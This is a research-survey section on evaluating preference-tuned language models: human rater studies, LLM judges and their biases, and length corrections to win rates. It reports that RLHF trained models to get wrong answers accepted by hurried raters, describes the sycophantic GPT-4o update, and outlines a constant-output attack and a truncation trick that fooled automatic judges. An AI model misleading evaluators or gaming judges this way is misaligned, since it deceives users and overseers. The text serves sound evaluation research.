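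The project also provided early human evidence of overoptimisation. Raters compared summaries from policies trained to different degrees against an earlier reward model. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

### InstructGPT, 2022

Ouyang and colleagues tested a broad range of instructions instead of one task. Their best-known result is that labellers preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. For the largest InstructGPT model, the win rate depended on the opponent:

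| Opponent | Win rate of InstructGPT | On the Elo scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with the customer's prompt alone | 85% | +301 |
| GPT-3 with added text that prepares it to follow instructions | 71% | +156 |
| The SFT model | 73% | +176 |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks | 78% | +220 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0, a similar collection | 79% | +230 |

The first two models compared with InstructGPT are both GPT-3 with the same weights, and they differ only in the introductory text placed before the instruction. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good introductory text, and the better attempt removed nearly half of InstructGPT's lead on the Elo scale. InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 without this text therefore reflects supervised fine-tuning and GPT-3's poor prompt as well as RLHF.

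The win rates are also not fully consistent with one another. The FLAN and T0 models won 30% and 27% of comparisons with the SFT model, while InstructGPT won 73%. From these rates, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that InstructGPT should beat FLAN and T0 87% and 88% of the time. In direct comparisons it won 78% and 79%, each plus or minus 4 percentage points. A rating computed only from matches against the SFT model would have overstated InstructGPT's lead over both.

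The second group of labellers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more than the original group, even though they had not taken the screening test. In a related experiment, reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of other labellers with 69.6%. Both results suggest that people similar to the training labellers share their preferences. However, all the labellers came from the same vendors, and most of those who answered a survey were under 35 and from the United States or Southeast Asia.

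The mean grades, on a scale from 1 to 7, mostly agreed with the win rates, though the two can differ because raters can rank answers that they grade equally. Suppose that on 60 of 100 prompts, raters give both models a 5 but rank the tuned model first, and on the other 40 they grade the tuned model one point lower. Its win rate is 60%, but its mean grade is 0.4 points below the opponent's.

Asking labellers more specific questions can show what improved in the answers they prefer. On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, labellers found invented facts in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. Specific questions can also reverse the ranking that overall preference gives. On prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, the SFT model's answers were the least toxic, but labellers liked them least, perhaps because they were very short or degenerate.

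### When people approve of wrong answers

A rater can prefer a false answer if it is well written and the mistake is hard to see. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers grade 900 answers from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked, and another group mark each answer for ten kinds of error. The tasks were writing news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the grade. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and details that contradicted the source text lowered it much less.

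The crowdworkers' error marks were also unreliable. When an answer had been written for a different prompt, they rated it as less factual too, even though they had been told to judge facts on their own merits. Their poor general impression of the answer apparently led them to find other faults in it.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write in an assertive or a cautious tone. They also checked a sample of the answers themselves, as an expert reference. The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Ratings for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. The expert reference is not fully independent, since the researchers knew what they were testing, but their strictness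 alone would not easily explain why the gap between their judgements and the crowdworkers' changed with tone.

This bias can produce an apparent gain when accuracy hasn't improved. Suppose two models each make a factual error in 30% of their answers, but one sounds cautious and the other confident. If raters catch two-thirds of the cautious model's errors and only a third of the confident model's, the apparent error rates are 20% and 10%. RLHF may then train models to sound confident. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. They call this evidence preliminary because it comes from one model that differs from the others in many ways.

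*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares human approval with correctness on programming problems and questions about long passages, where researchers could check the answers. Raters had only a few minutes to judge each output. After RLHF, they judged more outputs to be correct, although the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs.

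The researchers also ran the opposite experiment, rewarding the model only when its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the training did not reward good explanations, and the model's unconvincing ones led many people to choose "unsure".

| What training rewarded | Change in correctness | Change in human approval |
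|---|---|---|
| The usual RLHF reward | Little or none | Up |
| True correctness | Up | Slightly up, or down |

A study that reported only approval would make the first run look better. The size of the contrast depends on the time limit, because raters with more time to check would accept fewer wrong answers. The limit is still realistic, because users rarely spend an hour checking a reply.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

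An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made users' approval look like a poor guide outside the laboratory too. The version OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI described its testing in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model did well in standard evaluations, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers, and it had no test specifically for sycophancy.

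Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, but this is the company's early explanation and does not come from a controlled experiment. The favourable A/B tests are more important evidence here because they came from real users judging replies to their own prompts, which paid raters try to imitate. Users can enjoy an agreeable reply even if a month of such replies would leave them worse off.

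### Better-equipped raters

These failures occur partly because raters are hurried and unaided. When Hosking and colleagues read the outputs carefully themselves, they found errors that the crowdworkers had missed. Using experts, or giving ordinary raters better tools, may therefore narrow the gap between what raters approve of and what is correct.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI assistant affected people checking the facts in AI-written answers. The assistant made raters more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. When it showed only search results and evidence, they were better at judging when to trust it. Using the AI's confidence to choose between human and AI ratings was also more accurate than using either alone.

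This supports using assisted raters for factual claims, which evidence can settle. Assistance helps less with the GPT-4o problem, because raters can't look up whether a reply was too flattering. Experts also differ from the people who will use the model. A doctor may catch a wrong dose that a patient would miss, but misjudge which explanation the patient will understand. For questions of tone or taste, there may be no correct answer apart from what the people concerned prefer, and in that case their approval is a reasonable target. An evaluation that covers both kinds of question can report factual accuracy and preference separately.

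### When raters want different things

Even careful raters can disagree because they want different things, so the average win rate depends on which raters the researchers hire. Suppose one group prefers the tuned model 70% of the time and a second group prefers it 40% of the time. If the first group makes up 80% of the raters, the reported win rate is 64%. If the first group makes up only 30% of the eventual users, the win rate among users would be 49%, a slight loss.

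*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), the source of the South African president example, lets researchers examine such differences because it links every rating to a detailed profile of the rater. It includes samples chosen to match the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States, and it deliberately covers controversial and value-laden subjects. Participants wrote their own prompts, so unlike InstructGPT's labellers, they did not have to guess what somebody else wanted.

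The collection method affects which averages make sense. *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the data to study personalised models, explains that participants rated answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the underlying score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, and later ratings compared two of its answers, so only the opening ratings compare models directly. Averaging over whole conversations would give each model extra ratings from the people who had liked it most.

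People also use sliders differently. If one person scores models A and B at 80 and 70, and another scores them at 40 and 60, B has the higher mean, 65 against 60, even though each person prefers a different model. The second person may care more about the difference, or may just move the slider further. Pairwise choices avoid this problem but discard most of the information about how much people care.

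*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) analyses how much harm this loss can do. In its model, each user has a utility for every answer and chooses between answers according to a Bradley–Terry model. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility that was possible. If training has a KL limit, the best policy used for comparison must also satisfy it.

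Pairwise comparisons can favor the answer with lower average utility. Suppose answer A has a utility of 0.8 and answer B 0.5 for 60% of users, while A has a utility of 0 and B has 1 for the other 40%. If the chance of preferring A is logistic(10 × (A's utility − B's utility)), the first group picks A 95% of the time and the second almost never does. A wins 57% of comparisons, although its average utility is 0.48 and B's is 0.70. This happens because the first group's mild preference counts almost as much per person as the second group's strong one.

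The multiplier of 10 in this example is the paper's β, which measures how sharply choices respond to utility and is unrelated to the KL weight. The paper proves that when β is large, no method that learns from comparisons alone can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons, achieves this bound. RLHF does worse, since with a KL limit its distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it can be unbounded if the compared answers are not independent draws from one distribution.

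These are worst cases, not estimates of how much utility real users lose. The paper also leaves open how large RLHF's distortion is when the compared answers come from the reference policy, as they do in the standard recipe.

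## Judgements by language models

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model compare or grade answers instead. This LLM judge is cheap enough to run on every version of a model. Its judgements depend on the model used as the judge, its instructions and how researchers present the answers.

### From a prompt to a score

AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 instructions that represent what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early open chatbot. The tuned model and a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. It reads the two answers in random order and outputs the probability that the tuned model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of the 805 probabilities, so it is an expected win rate.

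The first version of AlpacaEval used a weaker opponent, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, so its scores are not comparable with those of version 2. Version 2's stronger opponent pushes small models towards the bottom of the scale. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) plays down its AlpacaEval 2 results because the models' win rates were too close together. Small differences near the bottom can also represent large improvements. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter SFT model won 3.7% of the time and its DPO-tuned version won 17.7%. This gain of 14 percentage points equals about 300 Elo points, while the same gain starting from 50% would equal about 100.

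Researchers sometimes keep a benchmark's instructions but change the opponent and the judge. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports an AlpacaEval 2.0 score of 70.8% for its best policy, while the best policy in Qu and colleagues' study scored 22.7%. Both scores include a correction for length, which the next section explains. Fu and colleagues used their own SFT model as the opponent and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

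MT-Bench uses grades instead of comparisons. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark, which has 80 questions in eight categories. Each question has a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each reply out of 10, and the score is the mean of the 160 grades, so a gain of 0.1 means 16 extra points across the 160 replies. In Qu and colleagues' study, the DPO model that gained 14 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 6.3 to 6.6 on MT-Bench.

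Arena-Hard selects its prompts from those that visitors typed into Arena. The model being tested and a fixed opponent, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, answer each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo compares the two answers. The leaderboard in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) gives a confidence interval for each win rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 79.3% and GPT-4o 79.2%, each plus or minus about 2 points, so the difference is too small to rank one above the other.

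| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | What the judge produces | Reported number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | Probability that the model's answer is better | Average probability |
| MT-Bench | 80 questions with follow-ups | None | Grade out of 10 for each reply | Mean grade |
| Arena-Hard (original version) | Prompts from Arena's visitors | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Verdict on two answers | Win rate with an interval |

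### Agreement with people in 2023

Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students, on pairs of answers that six models gave to the MT-Bench questions. On the first question of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with one another 81% of the time. These figures leave out every comparison in which either side called a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. That removed 484 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. With ties and reversals included, the figures were 66% and 63%, while random guessing would give 33%.

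Leaving out ties can also make a weak judge look almost as good as a strong one. On 3,000 votes from Arena's visitors, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time, Claude-v1 84% and GPT-3.5 83% when ties were left out. With ties included, the figures were 64%, 53% and 54%. The two weaker judges reached a consistent verdict less often, but usually agreed with people when they did.

Agreement also rose with the gap in strength between the two models being compared, from about 70% for similar models to nearly 100% for models far apart. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no instruction tuning, to GPT-4. A policy tuned with RLHF is usually much closer in strength to its SFT model than LLaMA-13B is to GPT-4, so 70% is the more realistic guide for most RLHF studies.

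### Tests of position, repetition and arithmetic

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of similar quality. The judges then compared each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Claude-v1 was also sensitive to the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and changing them raised its consistency to 56.2%. The pairs were deliberately hard to separate, so these rates overstate how inconsistent the judges are when answers clearly differ.

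Randomising the order of the responses prevents this bias from favouring either model on average, but the bias still pulls the win rate towards 50%, as careless human rating does. Judging every pair in both orders shows which verdicts change with the order, but requires twice as many judgements. If the tuned model wins in one order and ties in the other, Zheng and colleagues record a tie, as do Jindal and colleagues. Fu and colleagues add up the points from the two orders and record a win.

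To test whether judges favour longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and inserted a reworded copy of the list above the original, which added length but no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. All three judges correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical, so passing that easier check is weak evidence about length bias.

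Judges could also fail on problems they were able to solve. In 20 trials on maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times, apparently because it followed the reasoning in the answers it was judging. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced the failures to 6. The failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem without seeing the answers and the researchers then put its solution into the judging prompt.

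The judges in these tests are several generations old, so the percentages are out of date, but the tests are easy to repeat on whichever model a study uses as its judge.

### Measuring self-preference

A language model used as a judge may favour its own answers, a tendency called self-preference or self-bias. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to conclude whether the models were biased towards their own answers.

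The main difficulty is that the judge's own answers may really be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate quality from bias with a regression. In simplified form:

judge's score = a + b × human score + s (own answers only) + f (answers from the same model family only)

Here a is the judge's general leniency, b is how closely its scores follow the human ones, s is self-bias and f is bias towards related models. Suppose a is 0, b is 0.8 and s is 0.25. If people give the judge's own answer 0.3 and a rival's answer 0.6, the judge gives them 0.49 and 0.48. Self-bias has raised the score of the judge's own answer from 0.24 to 0.49, even though the two scores look fair.

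Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied this method to 5,364 answers from nine models, which also served as the judges. Three trained people rated every answer. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high, two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. Part of this pattern may come from noise in the human scores, which had an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28. The noise makes the regression remove too little of the real difference in quality, which could make strong models look biased towards themselves and weak ones against themselves.

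Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested newer judges on 620 questions from practising doctors. Eight models answered every question. Each then scored and ranked all eight answers, in random order and without knowing who had written them. The researchers measured self-preference in three ways:

- **Rank bias** is the average rank that the other seven judges gave an answer minus the rank its own model gave it.
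- **Score bias** is the score an answer received from its own model minus the average score from the other judges, on a scale from 0 to 5.
- **Own-answer win rate** is how often a judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's.

| Judge | Rank bias (places) | Score bias (points) | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
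| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

All eight judges had a positive rank bias, averaging 1.22 places. The other measures can suggest the opposite for the same judge. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did but ranked them more than two places higher, which can happen if it marks everyone's answers strictly. Qwen 3.5 122B rarely ranked its own answers above others, but only because they were weak, and it still placed them higher than the other judges did.

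Ansari and colleagues treat rank bias as the main measure because it holds the answer fixed and does not depend on how strictly a judge marks. However, rank bias has a ceiling, because no judge can rank an answer above first place. Claude Opus 5's win rate implies that it gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.04, so its bias of +0.97 means that the other judges ranked them at about 2.01. The largest bias it could have shown was therefore about 1.01 places, so its result does not clearly indicate a milder bias than GPT-5.6 Sol's +2.94.

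Hiding the models' names did not reduce the judges' bias toward their own answers. On 200 questions, the bias averaged 1.24 places in the ranking with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Removing the scoring criteria did not reduce it either. The judges probably respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning. However, the doctors' review of the answers is incomplete, so the study measures a judge's disagreement with other language models. A judge that ranks its own answer higher may therefore sometimes be right.

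A judge's self-preference partly cancels out in an RLHF study if the tuned model and the SFT model resemble the judge equally. It inflates the gain if training moves the model towards the judge's style, which can happen when a related model wrote or labelled the training data. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* notes that AlpacaEval 2 may favour models that learned from GPT-4's outputs. The bias can lower other models' scores, because the AlpacaEval 2 judge also wrote the responses they are compared against.

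### A change in the judge's instructions

In the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues tested how much the wording of the judge's prompt matters. They compared three models' summaries of Reddit posts with those of a common opponent, a PPO-trained policy sampled at temperature 0. GPT-4 judged each comparison with two prompts, and people judged the same summaries. The simple prompt asked which summary better covered the most important points. The concise prompt added that a summary should leave out unimportant details and that a good one is "both precise and concise".

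| | DPO | SFT model | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Agreement with people, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement with people, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between people | 65% | not measured | 87% |

DPO loses to PPO with the simple prompt and beats it with the concise one. The human figure for DPO comes from 272 judgements, so sampling error could move any of these win rates by several points. But GPT-4 judged the same outputs with both prompts, so chance in the sampling of summaries cannot explain the difference between the two results. Rafailov and colleagues had noticed that GPT-4 chose longer, more repetitive summaries than people did, and the extra wording in the concise prompt partly offset this.

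The main results use the concise prompt because its win rates were generally closer to the human ones. However, it slightly exaggerated the gap between DPO and the SFT model compared with the simple prompt. Against the same opponent, DPO's win rate was 15 percentage points higher than the SFT model's when humans judged, 20 points higher with the simple prompt, and 22 points higher with the concise prompt. The concise prompt brought both models' win rates closer to the human ones, but it raised DPO's by 7 points and the SFT model's by only 5.

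### Matching averages and matching decisions

The DPO column also shows that a judge can come closer to the human win rate while agreeing with people on fewer individual judgements. With the concise prompt, the judge's win rate was 54%, closer to the human rate of 58% than with the simple prompt, but it agreed with people on 67% of judgements rather than 70%.

In a clearer example, Fu and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, with PPO and a modified reward. They used GPT-5-nano to compare its answers with those of the SFT model, and two of the researchers then judged 200 of the same pairs.

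| Rater | Win rate of the tuned model | Agreement with GPT-5-nano | Cohen's kappa with GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 70.0% | 75.5% | 0.451 |
| Annotator 2 | 71.5% | 75.0% | 0.451 |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5% | | |

The win rates are within 3 percentage points of one another, but each annotator disagreed with the judge on about 50 of the 200 pairs. If there were no ties, the first annotator chose the tuned model on 26 pairs where the judge chose the SFT model, and the reverse happened on 23. These disagreements almost cancel, so the two win rates differ by only 3 wins, or 1.5 percentage points. Similar win rates are therefore weak evidence of good judgement. Two raters who choose at random, one picking the tuned model 70% of the time and the other 68.5%, would agree on only 57% of pairs.

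The two annotators agreed with each other on only 78.0% of the pairs (kappa 0.527), so GPT-5-nano was nearly as consistent with each of them as they were with each other. Its disagreement with them on a quarter of the pairs therefore does not show that it was wrong. It was a good substitute for the annotators in estimating this set's overall win rate.

A language model judge that matches human win rates for one policy may be less accurate for another, because errors that cancel in one comparison may not cancel in the next. Suppose a judge wrongly favours the longer answer in 50 of 200 pairs, and the longer answer comes from the tuned model in 25 of them and from the SFT model in the other 25. The errors cancel, so the judge's win rate is exactly right. If further training lengthens the tuned model's answers, the errors might split 40 to 10, and the judge would overstate that model's win rate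 by 15 percentage points. Fu and colleagues drew their 200 pairs from all stages of training, so their check supports the judge's average over the run but not its ranking of one stage against another.

High agreement does not guarantee an accurate average either. In the DPO study, judgements made with the concise prompt matched people's 79% of the time for the SFT model, much more often than for DPO. The SFT model's win rate was still 11 points too low because most of the errors went against it. The 21% disagreement rate and 11-point shortfall imply that about 16% of judgements were errors against the SFT model and 5% were errors in its favour.

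A validation study therefore needs three figures for each model compared: the judge's win rate, the human win rate, and how often the judge and humans agree on individual pairs. Researchers can also estimate how far the judge's errors shift the result if they count the disagreements in each direction. A later section covers statistical corrections that use these data.

### Answers written to fool the judge

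A judge that agrees with people on ordinary answers may still misjudge unusual ones. In October 2024, researchers showed that a "model" that ignores the prompt and always returns the same text could achieve high win rates on automatic benchmarks. The text contained no useful answer to any prompt, and a person would have rejected it at a glance. The researchers designed it to exploit how the judge reads its own prompt, in which the benchmark places the two answers among its instructions.

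Most policies that go wrong in training have not adapted to the judge in this way, so an independent judge can catch them. When Fu and colleagues ran PPO with the unmodified reward, the proxy reward kept rising, but DeepSeek-V3 preferred the result to the SFT model less than 1% of the time. The judge is less likely to catch such failures if developers train on its verdicts or repeatedly select the version it scores highest. An unfamiliar model's leaderboard score is also hard to interpret unless its developers publish the answers, because reading a few dozen would show whether the model gives the same answer to every prompt.

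### When the judge is retired

Many LLM judges are commercial models that their owners can withdraw. In earlier Arena-Hard evaluations of several preference-tuning methods, the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI has since retired. Nobody outside the company can now rerun those evaluations or score a new model with the same judge.

Qu and colleagues encountered this problem when they considered using Arena-Hard. They used GPT-4.1 to judge models released by an earlier project, all based on Llama 3 8B. They tested the models on both the original prompts and the hard prompts from version 2.0, which has a stronger opponent, o3-mini. CPO, SimPO, KTO and SLiC-HF in the table are other preference-tuning methods.

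| Model | Original prompts | Version 2.0 hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 26.4% | 9.2% |
| CPO | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| SimPO | 20.1% | 1.8% |
| DPO | 16.3% | 2.3% |
| KTO | 10.3% | 0.7% |
| SLiC-HF | 7.7% | 0.5% |

On Arena-Hard, every preference-tuned model scored below the SFT model, whereas preference tuning had generally raised scores on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. The methods also ranked in a substantially different order than in earlier Arena-Hard reports. One possible explanation is that GPT-4.1 gives lower scores to a style that the older judge rewarded. Qu and colleagues could not test this because they could not run both judges on the same answers, and other differences in the evaluation may have contributed. They left Arena-Hard out of their main results.

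Zheng and colleagues expected a change of judge to shift absolute scores more than pairwise results, since in a pairwise comparison the judge applies the same standard to both answers. So if one model scores 7.4 on MT-Bench with one judge and another model scores 7.1 with a different judge, the scores don't show which model is better.

If researchers publish every answer along with the exact judge version and prompt, others can later judge the old and new answers together. An open-weight judge also helps, because anyone can keep a copy and run the same version years later. If only the old scores are available, a new study has to generate new answers from the earlier models, including the SFT model, and judge them all.

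## Correcting win rates for length and style

Preference training often makes a model's answers longer, and both human and language-model judges tend to choose longer answers, so some of a reported gain may come from length. Researchers correct for this by regression or by comparing answers of similar length, and the corrected gain depends on which method they use.

### How much of the gain comes with length

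In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO in three settings. WebGPT has general questions and human choices between long answers. Stack has technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes determine the preferred answer. RLCD has conversations for which a language model wrote both answers and was told, for example, to be unhelpful when writing the worse one.

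To separate length from other improvements, "A Long Way to Go" groups answers by length in 20-token ranges and compares the rewards of PPO and SFT answers within each group. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each group, is the non-length reward gain. Suppose an SFT model's short answers score 1.0 and its long ones 2.0, and PPO adds 0.1 to both. If the share of long answers also rises from 10% to 90%, the mean reward rises from 1.1 to 2.0, a total gain of 0.9, but the non-length gain is only 0.1.

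The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a target length, regardless of their content.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of the gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
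| Win rate over the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few SFT and PPO answers had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the share was 15%. The win rates come from LLM judges on 500 prompts per setting, so the small differences between the last two rows could be due to chance.

The length-only reward reproduced the usual win rates, but the judges may not have been rewarding length alone. Singhal and colleagues also tried picking the longest of eight SFT answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer than the length-only policy's but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons, so training for length had apparently changed the content too. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty helped by discouraging repetitive padding, since without it the length-only policy won only 53% and 51% on the same two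 settings.

They traced much of the problem to the reward models. On WebGPT, labellers preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs, but the reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt correlated with their length at 0.72. Balancing the training pairs by length helped in one setting, Stack, where the resulting policy wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's, and beat the standard PPO policy 57% of the time. On RLCD, the policy trained with the same change beat standard PPO only 44% of the time.

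Later work confirms that answers can improve without getting longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard reinforcement learning method doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that took length into account kept the average at 1,178 tokens and raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8.

Training prompts also affect response length. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that a base model averaged 668 tokens on AlpacaEval. Training it against a reward model raised that average to 729 when the training prompts were chat and lowered it to 400 when they were maths. Length can also grow for reasons other than a reward model's bias. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that length increased rapidly during RLHF, but mostly in the model's reasoning before the answer, which the reward model did not receive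 as input.

### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues designed the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval to estimate what the win rate would be if the tuned model's answers were as long as the opponent's. They start from the probability p that the judge gives to the tuned model's answer being better. A logistic regression then models the log-odds of p on each instruction x as the sum of three terms:

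ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ + φ × tanh(Δ/s) + ψ × γ(x)

- **The model term, θ,** is the tuned model's general advantage over the opponent.
- **The length term** uses Δ, the length of the tuned model's answer minus the length of the opponent's, and s, the standard deviation of these differences. The coefficient φ is the strength of the length effect for this model. The function tanh levels off, so an advantage of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and an advantage of two as 0.96.
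- **The instruction term** uses γ(x), the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ, the extent to which this model's results vary with difficulty. It makes the other estimates more precise, because models do better on some instructions than on others.

First, a joint regression on all the models on the leaderboard, with ψ fixed at 1, estimates the difficulty γ(x) of each of the 805 instructions. A separate regression for each model then estimates its θ, φ and ψ. Because these difficulties stay fixed, adding a new model doesn't change the older models' scores.

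To get the corrected score, the researchers set the length term to zero, convert the log-odds back to probabilities and average them:

length-controlled win rate = average over x of logistic(θ + ψ × γ(x))

Suppose θ is −0.5, φ is 0.8, and the tuned model's answers to two instructions are each one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61. If the instruction terms are +0.4 and −0.4, the calculation is:

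| | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds with length | 0.51 | −0.29 | |
| Win probability with length | 62% | 43% | 53% |
| Log-odds without length | −0.10 | −0.90 | |
| Win probability without length | 48% | 29% | 38% |

The model appears slightly better than its opponent before the correction and clearly worse after it.

The corrected score still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 38% into 62%. Simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by answer length, would generally not have these properties.

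The regression estimates the length coefficient from differences between one model's own answers. If the model's longer answers also tend to contain more information, they may win because of that content, and the regression will attribute part of that advantage to length.

### How well the correction works

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. A good correction should make the score depend less on this instruction.

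| Model | Raw win rate, concise → detailed | Controlled win rate, concise → detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.9% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 23.0% → 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 18.2% → 30.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 23.2% | 21.6% → 33.8% |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap between the two instructions fell from 41.4 to 9.7 percentage points. For Claude 2.1, it fell only from 15.2 to 12.1 points, though the drop was proportionally larger in log-odds, from 1.16 to 0.67. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since asking for detail can add useful information.

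The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models closer to Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, though this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena's voters saw the answers at their natural lengths, so if the improvement is real, it suggests that the raw AlpacaEval score favored longer answers more than those voters did.

The largest falls in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. The win rate of a Mistral model tuned with DPO, which answered with the best of 16 samples, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and the model lost eight places. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote much shorter answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the hypothesis that developers of open models had exploited the benchmark's length bias.

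Developers could also exploit the correction by cutting every weak answer to a few characters and leaving the strong ones alone. The short answers always lose, so the regression attributes their losses to length and predicts that they would do well at full length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the manipulated score to 12.2% and barely changed the scores of ordinary models.

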